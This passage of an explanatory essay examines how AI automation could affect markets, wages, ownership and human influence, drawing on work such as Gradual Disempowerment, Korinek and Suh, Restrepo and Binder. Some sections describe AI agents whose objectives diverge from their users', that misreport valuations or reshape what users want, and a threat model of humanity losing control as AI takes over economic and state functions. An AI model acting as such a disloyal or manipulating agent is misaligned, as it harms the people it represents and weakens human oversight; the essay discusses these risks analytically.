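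A shared place has an owner, so the people who use it could pay to keep it open. Suppose a pub is worth £400,000 as a business and a developer offers £600,000 to turn it into flats. If 300 regulars would each pay £1,000 to keep it open, the pub is worth £700,000 as a pub. The owner will still sell to the developer unless somebody collects the money, and each regular would rather the others paid. Since 2012, English law has let community groups delay some sales of this kind for six months while they try to raise the money, but the delay doesn't make the regulars more willing to pay.

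Regulars may also value the pub as a place where they belong, and putting a price on that may feel to them like pricing a friendship. If they refused to name a price, their refusal would count in a market as no bid.

### What prices do well

The strongest defence of prices is that they carry information nobody could gather in one place. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek used the example of tin. If a mine closes or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price rises and thousands of firms use less, though hardly any of them know why. A planner would need to know how easily each firm could switch to something else, and much of that knowledge exists only in the experience of the people who work there. Central planners in the Soviet Union struggled with this problem for decades.

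The grain example doesn't refute Hayek. The price of one coin gave the farmers accurate information about how much buyers would pay. It left out the worker's hunger because he had nothing to pay with, but a planner who abolished prices to help him would lose the information they provide about everyone else.

The second welfare theorem says that, under somewhat stronger assumptions than the first, a market can reach any Pareto efficient outcome if a government first redistributes wealth in the right way. If the worker owned shares that paid him 40 coins a week, he could buy his 40 units of grain again without price controls or rationing. On this view, the problem is who owns things rather than how the market sets prices.

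This is right in theory, and Coles and Hammond prove that the second theorem holds even when survival is at stake. In practice, though, the theorem requires taxes that people can't reduce by changing what they do, and real taxes on income or investment don't meet that standard. Under full automation, taxes couldn't discourage people from working, because there would be no jobs, but they could still discourage investment in machines. The theorem also assumes a government willing to redistribute. The people it would tax may have more influence than the people it would help, especially if the people it would help no longer do any work that the economy needs.

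### Letting AI agents do the bargaining

AI might also let people express values that markets have so far missed. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining cost nothing. Usually it costs too much, because people have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce the deal. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier proposes that AI agents could do all this for them in moments. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The idea has drawn official interest in Britain, where Obadia (2026) argues in a programme thesis for the research agency ARIA that AI is already collapsing these costs.

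In one of Krier's examples, a family has a child with asthma. Their agent asks a high price for letting diesel lorries use the street, and a delivery firm's agent either pays or finds another route. If a neighbour goes into labour, the agents drop the price to zero to clear the way. In another example, 10,000 people living near a factory form a coalition almost instantly and demand payment before the factory may pollute more. This kind of bargaining would be a real gain, because today a factory's owners can often ignore people who are too scattered to organise, and a general ban blocks emergency journeys as well as pleasure trips.

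Even if bargaining were easy, however, markets would still give more weight to the preferences of people with more money. Suppose lorry fumes would do two families equal harm and each would give up a tenth of its income to avoid them. A family on £15,000 a year would pay £1,500, while a family on £150,000 would pay £15,000. Agents that bargained perfectly for both families would therefore send the lorries past the poorer one. Similarly, an agent bargaining for the worker without a wage would get him no grain.

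Krier accepts that a poor farmer may sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs the cash, and that society has to choose who holds which rights before the bargaining starts. That choice could help a lot, because a poor family with a legal right to clean air has something valuable to sell. He also suggests vouchers so that everyone can afford a capable agent, and equal votes instead of payments for some community decisions. But it is unclear which decisions those are, because his essay lists neighbourhood character among the matters for equal votes and later describes a developer settling the same matter by paying homeowners.

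Agents would also have trouble saving the pub. An agent that served its user well might report that he valued the pub at £100 when he really valued it at £1,000, so that others would cover the difference. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal unless it receives an outside subsidy or forces someone to take part. Faster negotiation doesn't change this. Krier would charge a fee to people who demand absurdly high prices for their consent, which could discourage holdouts but not people who understate how much they care.

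The agents would also have to be loyal. In Perrier's model, an AI agent has an objective that may differ from the welfare of the person it represents. If that agent hires a second one and the second hires a third, the differences at each step add up. An agent could also change what its user wants, and Perrier argues that satisfying an induced want is not the same as satisfying one the person formed freely. Krier expects competition to drive out disloyal agents. That seems likely where users can check the results, such as the price of a flight, but less likely where they can't, such as whether an agent has slowly made them lonelier.

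### Whether preferences are a good record of values

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that the problem starts earlier, with the use of preferences to represent what people care about. A preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the reasons. Someone who puts a career before a family may be ambitious or may be giving in to pressure, and the choice looks the same either way. Likewise, someone who scrolls through social media until two in the morning appears to want to, even if they would rather stop.

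They describe how information about what people want gets lost as it passes between institutions. A person joins a site to feel close to friends. The site's software measures how long she stays, its managers count daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Even if everyone does their job honestly, none of these measures shows whether she feels close to her friends.

AI agents may have the same weakness. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 research papers on giving AI systems human values and found that most use preferences as a stand-in for values, which they never define. Their selection method made this result more likely, because they chose from papers that cite four well-known works, all of which train AI on people's preferences. The sample also covers only 2016 to 2024. The finding still matters because those four works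 shaped how companies train their models.

Edelman and colleagues want richer records, which they call thick models of value. In one experiment they describe, an AI system interviewed Americans about how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asked what they would pay attention to in such a choice. Some people who at first wanted ChatGPT to quote the Bible against abortion came to focus on whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which values were wiser in that situation, and 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

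For markets, Edelman and colleagues propose intermediaries that would bargain for thousands of customers at once and pay suppliers according to how much the customers' lives improved. A gym, which today can profit from members who never come, would earn money when its members stayed fit. This addresses the thinness of preferences better than Krier's plan does, but it gives great power to whoever measures the improvement. Companies would try to influence the measure, as they already do with ratings and test scores. Someone would also have to decide whether a desire reflects a value, like a climber's for the next mountain, or an addiction, like a gambler's for the next bet. Edelman and colleagues accept that their approach is still mostly theoretical. The intermediaries would also depend on customers with money, so they would do nothing for the worker unless somebody else paid for him.

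### GDP and its possible replacements

GDP adds up output at market prices, so it has the same hidden weights as the market. Suppose one person's income rises by 10%, from 90 to 99, while another's halves, from 10 to 5. Their total income grows by 4%, but the average of their two percentage changes is a fall of 20%. In 1974 the economists Hollis Chenery and Montek Ahluwalia proposed measuring growth with equal weights for everyone, or extra weight for the poor, but governments kept using the total.

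Defenders of GDP usually argue that it tracks welfare well enough. In 2016, Charles Jones and Peter Klenow combined consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality into one measure of welfare. It correlated closely with GDP per person across countries, though the gaps between the two measures were often large for particular countries. This is good evidence about economies in which most people live on what they earn from work, but we can't infer from it whether the correlation would hold if most people no longer did.

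Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, expects AI to weaken the link between market measures and well-being. Output could grow while people lost trust, health or control over their lives, and GDP would barely count a very useful digital service if its price fell almost to zero. Ruan would keep GDP and prices as partial signals and define value as a lasting contribution to what people and communities can do and be. Below certain thresholds, a gain in one area could not make up for a loss in another, so extra fuel could not compensate a worker who had no food.

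Ruan has deliberately left out a formula, so a statistical office couldn't yet calculate the measure. It would have to choose the thresholds and decide how to compare harms such as loneliness and illness, and people would disagree about both. GDP also depends on such choices, but they are hidden in its prices, which makes it easier to calculate but no more neutral. A better measure could show a government that some of its people no longer benefited from growth, but the worker would still need an income, a share in the machines or a claim on the state to buy grain.

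## Human labour as the link between growth and welfare

People need money for their needs to count in a market, and most get it by working. Firms have needed their work, so growth could not leave them out entirely. *The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument. Since the industrial revolution, machines have multiplied what one worker can produce, perhaps by a thousand, but they still produced nothing without workers, so their owners needed people to run them. As the work became more complicated, owners also needed people who could read. Workers were customers too, and a mill that made far more cloth needed a public that could afford to buy it.

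The essay describes the prosperity that followed as a balance between different people's self-interest, reached after a lot of strife. It then imagines 10,000 people who own all the AI systems and robots. These owners could trade their machines' output among themselves and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. A strike wouldn't hurt them because they don't need the strikers' labour, and people who revolted would face robot soldiers that never hesitate to shoot.

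History supports a weaker version of the argument. After the Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people, wages rose in England despite a 1351 law meant to hold them down. But over the next few centuries, landlords in much of eastern Europe tied scarce peasants to the land. Cotton planters in the American South depended completely on enslaved people, and several southern states made it a crime to teach them to read. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%.

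Workers can be essential to an economy and still receive very little from it. They did best when they could also leave, organise or vote. It would still matter a great deal if growth no longer depended on human labour, because workers' threats to leave or strike only work on someone who needs their labour.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from the economy to culture and the state. They think humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling and without any sudden jump in what AI can do. They make six claims:

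1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these systems explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
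4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, people could lose the power to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends most on implicit influence, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. A government that wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will shoot. A company that sells something harmful needs staff who can live with that, and may have to pay them extra. Nobody designed these checks, and they would disappear if AI systems did both jobs.

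Kulveit and colleagues use two figures to show how much the American economy relies on people. About 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. They describe labour's share as remarkably stable for over a century, but the narrower official measure has fallen by about eleven percentage points since 2000. Neither figure directly measures how much influence people have. A pensioner's shopping counts towards the 70% although no employer needs her, and a well-paid engineer may have no say in what her company makes.

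They expect firms to hand over work and decisions to AI because those that insist on human oversight will be slower than their rivals. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers also have to pay social contributions and follow safety rules for human workers, but face few such costs for AI. Expectations about AI could speed this up. A student who thinks AI will soon do all translation won't spend four years learning to translate, so firms find fewer translators and rely on AI sooner.

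Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a case in which people may still live well, getting richer through investments or government payments, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and larger audiences than before but little influence over the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI-run firms outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment might be almost free while housing is unaffordable.

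The milder outcome could turn into the worse one. If a woman's income doubles while the whole economy grows a hundredfold, her share of total income falls to a fiftieth of what it was. She can buy more of anything that machines make cheaply, but the rent on her flat may rise with the economy rather than with her income.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters and public opinion may not stop this, because the economy, the state and culture can also influence each other in harmful ways. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to sway politicians and the public. Fixing one system can also make people rely more on another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, its citizens depend on it for money, but it no longer needs their taxes. It might also have automated its police, and its citizens might get their news, advice and company from AI systems, which could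 make it harder for them to organise.

This is a convincing account of how the damage could spread, but it doesn't include an estimate of how likely that is or how fast it would happen. People can also use the same connections to protect themselves. Workers who fear for their jobs can vote for limits on AI companies' lobbying. They have the most leverage now, while employers still need them.

### The comparison with oil states

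Some governments already get most of their income from oil or another resource rather than from their people's work. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a future AI economy with these rentier states. A government that relies on taxes gains from schools, roads and honest courts because they make its citizens more productive, while one that relies on oil can get by with only what it needs to export the oil. Economists call the poor record of many such countries the resource curse.

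Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies the same incentives as oil, but stronger. Oil still requires some workers and will eventually run out, while AI could replace the workers and keep improving. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, and a large rise in that share would be one sign that the curse was taking hold.

Norway is the obvious counterexample. It gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil and has saved more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine attribute this to the stable democracy and capable civil service that Norway had before it found oil. Several countries that lead in AI today also have both, which is a good reason for hope. But most of Norway's revenue still comes from elsewhere and most Norwegian adults have jobs, so its example only shows that a democracy can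 share a windfall while it still needs its workers.

A ruler may also look after people because he fears them. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two countries with similar resource income per person that had each kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. They argue that threats of revolt push rulers to spend on welfare, and Oman's sultan had faced a serious rebellion. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap drones could end rulers' fear of revolt.

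Researchers still disagree about the resource curse. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found in 2011 that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Political scientist Michael Ross finds a harmful effect only from the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. The comparison with oil points to a real temptation for governments but is a poor guide to how many would give in to it.

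### Why wages could collapse before machines can do everything

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds a more dangerous pattern for wages than a small decline each year, which might give people time to react. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task a human can.) The paper's model divides work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, and that level rises over time. The economy needs all the tasks, and more of one is a poor substitute for another.

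Automation raises wages at first because machines do plenty of the easy tasks and labour becomes scarce in the rest. As automation spreads, the same number of workers crowd into fewer tasks, until labour is no longer scarce. This happens when the fraction of tasks machines can do reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of machinery and L is the amount of labour, in comparable units. With ten times as much machinery as labour, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

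The table applies their equations to that case, assuming that tasks are very hard to substitute for one another. Output and wages are scaled to equal 1 when machines can do none of the tasks.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
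| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise more than sixfold, then fall 85% as machines become able to do the next 8% of tasks. Some tasks still require people at that point, but not enough to employ everyone, so the remaining workers compete directly with machines.

Korinek and Suh also simulate four futures in which people keep investing in new machinery. If automation continues at its old pace and some tasks always remain for people, output and wages both grow by around 2% a year. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up, while output growth settles at 18% a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth future, a burst of automation lowers wages, but many hard tasks remain for people, and wages recover from about the ninth year as investment catches up. These scenarios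 are illustrative, since the 20-year and five-year timings come from a guess the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023.

Scarce land or minerals make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add a resource that is in fixed supply and earns a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even at the old pace of automation. Using AI for research improves the outlook, because better technology raises the return to everything, including labour.

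### Higher pay and a vanishing share

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo is more optimistic about wages and more pessimistic about the labour share. He assumes that computers can eventually do any job at some finite cost and that computing power keeps growing. That cost sets a ceiling on pay. If $30 of computing can replace an hour of accounting, no firm will pay an accountant $40 an hour. But computing power is always limited and has other uses, so the accountant's work still has some value.

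In the simplest version of his model, output is A × (Q + H), where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace all the workers, and A is the output per unit of computing power. Workers receive A × H, so the labour share is H/(Q + H). Suppose A is 1, H is 200, and workers earned 100 in total before AGI. Their total pay doubles to 200 and then stays there while the economy keeps growing. Their share of income falls from 50% when Q is 200 to 10% when Q is 1,800 and 1% when Q is 19,800.

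Restrepo also argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so no competitive market would pay them less than that. But the proof assumes that the old economy has no computing power. Today's wages already benefit from a great deal of machinery, so the guarantee doesn't protect them. In Korinek and Suh's model, the final wage also equals the wage in an economy without automation, but with their starting values this is little more than a third of the initial wage.

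The zone also needs land and energy, which the owners of AGI will want too. Restrepo accepts that his guarantee fails if other resources are scarce. He answers that AGI would help supply more of them, and that the total of wages and rents would still rise. But that total could rise while tenants, who pay rent rather than receive it, become worse off.

The labour share might take a long time to reach zero. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all the world's computers together match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But the estimate of computing capacity dates from 2023, and replacing an accountant may take far less computing than imitating her whole brain. If a shortage of computing power is holding automation back, Restrepo expects wages to change gradually. If firms are waiting for better algorithms instead, some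 workers could suddenly lose much of their pay.

### Comparative advantage and the human touch

Many economists answer fears about automation with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, and a woman can write one report or cook two meals. In the time it takes to cook one meal, the machine could write five reports, but she could write only half a report. It makes sense for her to cook while the machine writes, even though the machine is better at both.

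Comparative advantage determines which work a worker should do, but it doesn't guarantee that the work will pay enough to live on. If an hour of her cooking saves six minutes of a machine's time, nobody will pay her more for that hour than those six minutes cost, which may not cover her food and rent. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage over tractors in something, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, because most cost more to feed than their work was worth.

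Restrepo adds that the division of labour breaks down as computing power grows. If machines wrote more and more reports while the number of human cooks stayed the same, meals would hold the economy back, and it would become worthwhile to have machines cook too. He calls such essential work "bottleneck" work and expects machines to do all of it eventually. People might keep the work that growth doesn't depend on, such as hospitality or live performance. Restrepo calls this only an "intriguing possibility" for much of today's work, though Fortune (2026) reported it as an argument that most human work won't be automated. Pay for the jobs left to people would also stay below the cost of automating them.

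That ceiling disappears if customers specifically want a person to do the work. If people always spend a tenth of their income on services from other people, however good the machines are, labour always gets at least a tenth of national income, and wages grow as fast as the economy. Korinek and Suh similarly find that enough "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, could keep wages rising even if machines were able to do everything.

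Restrepo doubts that people would keep preferring humans. He imagines an AI therapist as skilled as the best in the world, available at any hour and never tired, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. Many patients probably wouldn't. But people still watch human chess players, although computers have beaten the best of them since the 1990s, and a machine can't be someone's old friend, however much computing power it has. The disagreement is about how much of the work we pay people for we would still want a human to do if AI could do it as well or better.

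Human work also requires someone able to pay for it. Parents may want a human teacher for their children, but Drago and Laine point out that schools need funding, and governments may see less reason to educate future workers. If most income goes to the owners of machines, human services may largely mean serving those owners. Domestic service was the most common job for British women before the First World War, but few of their granddaughters wanted to do that work.

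### Living on shares or government payments

People who own enough of the automated economy don't need wages. Suppose shares return 18% a year, in line with growth in Korinek and Suh's scenarios of full automation. Someone with $200,000 in shares would receive $36,000 a year and could live on it, but someone with $10,000 would receive $1,800 and would have to sell the shares to eat. More than half of American households own some shares, but the poorer half of households own about 1% of the total, and most people in the world own none. Spreading ownership would therefore have to start before wages fell.

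The essay on LessWrong also questions whether shares would be worth anything if a few people controlled the machines that keep order. It suggests giving every citizen part of a cryptographic key, so that nobody could command the AI systems without wide consent, but says it is unclear how to do this without letting one person block everything.

Government payments could reach people who own nothing, and they would be easy to fund. If output grew tenfold, a 10% tax on it would raise as much as the whole economy produced before. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, proposed an income for all Americans funded by taxes on capital. The essay objects that this relies on the goodwill of the people paying, since they would get nothing in return.

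Democracies can support people whose labour they don't need. Retired people do little paid work, yet they receive some of the largest payments that rich countries make, partly because they vote. But they also paid taxes for decades, and their working children would otherwise have to support them. No democracy has yet had to support a majority that has never worked and isn't expected to.

### Work in late 2026

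*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much freelance work AI can do alone. It uses 240 real projects, including animations, building designs and data analysis. A typical project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compared each AI's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

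By July 2026 the best score was 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Some of the gain came from how people set the agents up. In the July round, a second AI checked the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes, and the winning model could spend $150 on a project, the others $50. Even so, going from one project in forty to two in five within about a year is fast.

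The index leaves out physical work and any project that requires talking to people. The agent also gets a complete brief, whereas employees spend much of their day finding out what somebody wants. The score therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

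The American job market shows little sign of AI replacing workers on a large scale. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though employment fell by 6,000, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the well over 1.5 million people whom American employers usually lay off or dismiss each month. Goldman also estimates that building data centres has added 319,000 construction jobs above the earlier trend.

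The layoff count could be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than weak sales. Another may use AI to avoid hiring graduates, which would not appear in the count. Unemployment figures also leave out people who have stopped looking for work.

Even excellent employment and pay figures couldn't rule out the futures in these models. Restrepo, like Korinek and Suh, assumes that wages adjust until everybody has work, so the labour share could fall almost to zero without any unemployment. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages also peak just before they collapse. Low unemployment and decent pay show that employers still need workers today, but both would look much the same a few years before employers stopped needing workers.

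## Whether an economy can grow without human consumers

Many people think AI-driven economic progress can't run free of human social values, because workers are also customers. They argue that if machines took all the jobs, hardly anyone could afford what the machines made, and growth would stop. O'Reilly's *AI and the Next Economy* argues that an economy has to match production with demand, and that demand needs purchasing power spread across many people. Martin Ford made the same argument years earlier in *The Lights in the Tunnel*.

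Output needs buyers, but they don't have to be households. Firms also buy goods, and when one buys a lathe, GDP counts the purchase as investment. Consumer spending makes up most of American GDP, but in China households buy only about 40% of output, and investment accounts for roughly the same share.

The Soviet Union roughly quadrupled its steel output between 1928 and 1937, although millions of its people starved in 1932 and 1933. The state was the customer, and much of the steel went into factories and machines. Industry could therefore grow very fast while consumers went without, but it still needed millions of workers and had to feed them.

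### A loop of steel and robots

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?*, the 2016 Slate Star Codex post about the battery firm, also describes an economy of just two companies. One uses mining robots to produce steel, and the other uses steel to produce mining robots. They trade with each other and keep expanding, whether or not anyone else wants steel or robots.

Alexander doubted that companies would form a closed loop, selling only to one another, except by accident. The first companies had to sell to people, later ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every chain of customers should end with a person. He thought every chain of shareholders should too, since a person must have put up the first money. A rich person could pay for a closed loop but would have little reason to.

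He did mention one accident, in which two sellers' pricing programs pushed a book about fly genetics above $20 million. One program kept its price just below its rival's, and the other kept its price about 27% above. But the loop changed only the prices, and nobody bought the book or printed more copies because of it.

He was less sure about long chains of firms. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and the nearest person, and each serves its customer slightly badly, the mine may do very little for anybody. His argument also explains only how companies begin. The battery firm began by serving parents but later found better customers.

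In the 1930s, the mathematician John von Neumann modeled an economy in which industries turn goods into other goods and everything left over goes back into production. He worked out the fastest steady rate at which such an economy can grow, now called the von Neumann growth rate.

Suppose one robot makes 9 tonnes of steel in a period and then wears out, and a factory needs 4 tonnes and one period to make a robot. One robot makes 9 tonnes of steel in the first period, and the factory turns that steel into 9/4 = 2.25 robots in the second. The economy therefore grows by a factor of 2.25 every two periods, or an average of √2.25 = 1.5 per period. To grow by the same factor every period, it must start with 6 tonnes of steel per robot. If it starts with 100 robots and 600 tonnes, it has 150 robots and 900 tonnes one period later, and then 225 robots and 1,350 tonnes.

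The same numbers determine the price of a robot. If a robot costs p tonnes, the mining company spends p tonnes and gets 9 tonnes back, a return of 9/p. The robot company spends 4 tonnes and gets a robot worth p tonnes, a return of p/4. Investors will fund both companies only if the returns are equal, so p² = 36 and a robot costs 6 tonnes. Both companies then turn every tonne they invest into 1.5 tonnes, so the rate of return equals the growth rate.

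If people consume a third of all output, 900 tonnes becomes 600 and 150 robots becomes 100, which is what the economy started with, so it doesn't grow. If they consume a tenth, the economy grows by 35% a period, compared with 50% if they consume nothing.

Human wants enter this model only through workers' food and clothing, which von Neumann treated as goods that production uses up, like coal. If each robot needed a human crew that used up 5 of its 9 tonnes, the remaining 4 would only be enough to replace the robot, and the economy would never grow. Automating the crew's work would raise growth from zero to 50%, because the crew would no longer have to be fed. The growth rate does not measure the value of feeding the crew, which a person might reasonably consider the purpose of the mine.

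### How fast real industry could copy itself

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, did the same calculation for the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), using 398 industries instead of two. He used 2017 government tables of what each industry buys from the others, and other official data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out.

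Binder first treated labour as free, then added other costs one at a time. These are his results for factories running around the clock, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing added | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and fuel added | 0.70 | 12 months |
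| Delays in building and delivery added | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Human consumption added | 0.32 | 26 months |

(The rates compound continuously, so 0.59 means growth of about 80% over a year.)

Consuming a third of output stopped growth in the steel economy, but consumption only slows growth in Binder's economy. The steel economy has to replace every robot each period, while real buildings last for decades and most machines for years. Real industry therefore has more left over after replacing what wears out, and people can consume nearly half of that surplus while output still doubles about every two years.

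The result depends on several large assumptions:

- Machines can do every job. A robot body costs $30,000, and one server does the thinking of more than a hundred workers.
- Technology doesn't otherwise improve, which makes the estimate more cautious.
- The economy has already shifted towards industries that build more industry. Machinery, for example, has grown from about 1% of output to 17%. Binder expects the shift to take several years.
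- The country trades with nobody.

The estimate is not very sensitive to the cost of machines. If robots and computing were ten times as expensive, the doubling time would rise from about eleven months to eighteen, before the allowances for mining and delays. Binder also got broadly similar results for most of the other rich countries he checked.

Energy is a bigger problem. Binder estimates that building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's recoverable oil. With solar power and four hours of battery storage, the rate before construction delays falls from 0.79 to 0.45. When a reader objected that four hours isn't enough, he agreed. Other readers expect computer chips to hold growth back, which Binder doubts but has not examined closely.

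Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar figure by other methods. It tentatively estimates that robots able to build more robots could double in number in about a year with current physical technology. The most recent doubling in the number of robots took six years. This gives Binder's estimate some support, but both estimates assume AI that can already do the thinking.

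Binder argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation won't happen. He is right that the industrial data don't rule out very fast growth, but they also don't show that anyone would choose it. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

### Owners who spend fall behind

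People could own the automated economy at the start and still end up with a tiny part of it. According to Sahil Sharma's *Growth Without Us* (2026), if the interest rate equals the growth rate, as it does in the steel economy, and owners consume a fraction c of their wealth each year, their share of the economy falls at rate c.

The owners' wealth earns interest at rate r, but they spend a fraction c of it each year, so it grows at r − c. The economy grows at r. After t years, the owners' share of wealth is therefore e^(−ct) times what it was, which means it halves in about 0.69/c years. That is about 17 years if they spend 4% of their wealth a year, and 69 years if they spend 1%.

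Today owners can usually spend some of their wealth without their share of the economy shrinking, because returns on wealth tend to exceed growth. If stocks return 5% and the economy grows by 3%, an owner can spend 2% of her wealth each year and keep her share. That margin disappears when the rest of the economy reinvests everything.

A falling share would disempower the owner only in relative terms. If growth and interest were both 30% a year and she spent 4% of her wealth each year, she would be about 90 times richer after 17 years, even though her share had halved.

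When one person's share of wealth shrinks because of her spending, the lost share goes to someone who spends less. If people owned everything and all spent 4% of their wealth a year, the economy would grow 4 points more slowly than the interest rate, and people would still own all of it. Sharma's result therefore implies a threat to humanity as a whole only if a large amount of wealth has no human spending it. Alexander imagined something like this when he described a philanthropist who sets up an automated fund to support mathematical research. He thought such funds would matter little because they would hold little of the money, but a small fund that spends nothing will eventually overtake a large one that keeps spending part of its wealth.

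*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI systems own capital themselves. They respect people's property, yet the human share of the economy gradually shrinks towards zero. Companies could have the same effect without any change in who may own property. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) argues that firms that pay their profits to households would lose out to firms that keep their profits and grow.

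Shareholders have reason to object, because a company that will never pay them anything is worth nothing to them. They can vote out the directors, at least while the shareholders are people and the law backs them.

Lawmakers have worried before about wealth that nobody spends. The London merchant Peter Thellusson, who died in 1797, left most of his fortune of more than half a million pounds to accumulate untouched until his sons and the grandsons then living had died. Some people feared that the fund would come to hold a large part of the nation's wealth, and in 1800 Parliament restricted such trusts. The fear turned out to be exaggerated, because legal costs and bad management had used up most of the growth by the time the heirs received the money in the 1850s. An automated fund might lose less to mistakes and legal fees.

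### Why would anyone want the growth?

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. Another reader answered that a player in a factory-building game on an alien planet doesn't need the local animals to want the factory's products. The first reader replied that this assumes people have lost control, and that as long as people keep it, growth should depend on how fast they want more things.

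Alexander also struggled to find a use for what an economy spreading across the galaxy would produce for a few billion people. The best use he could suggest was supplying water from glaciers on Pluto to people who already have everything.

But owners may want things other than consumption. Someone in the same discussion suggested arms races and plans to remake the world for a religion or an ideology, neither of which has a natural limit. Binder adds that after two years, a country that reinvests everything would have about twice the output of a rival that started at the same size and reinvested only half. The growth-share calculation for competing societies works the same way. So each country could prefer a world with moderate growth and still build factories because it fears the other. Fear of a rival seems the most likely reason for people to finance a loop that does nothing for consumers,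 since governments already spend heavily on weapons they hope never to use.

Without some such motive, investors could lose confidence. The price of 6 tonnes of steel per robot only compares the loop's two products with each other. An investor who wants neither needs to believe that somebody will later give her something she does want in exchange. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers could use. Cable makers had plenty of orders until investors stopped believing in future customers, and then orders collapsed.

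In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas starts with an imaginary island of 100 workers and 10 owners, who live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over the fishing and harvesting, so the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island sells 200 items a day although its machines could produce 10,000. The owners won't build more machines, because they have no use for what those machines would make.

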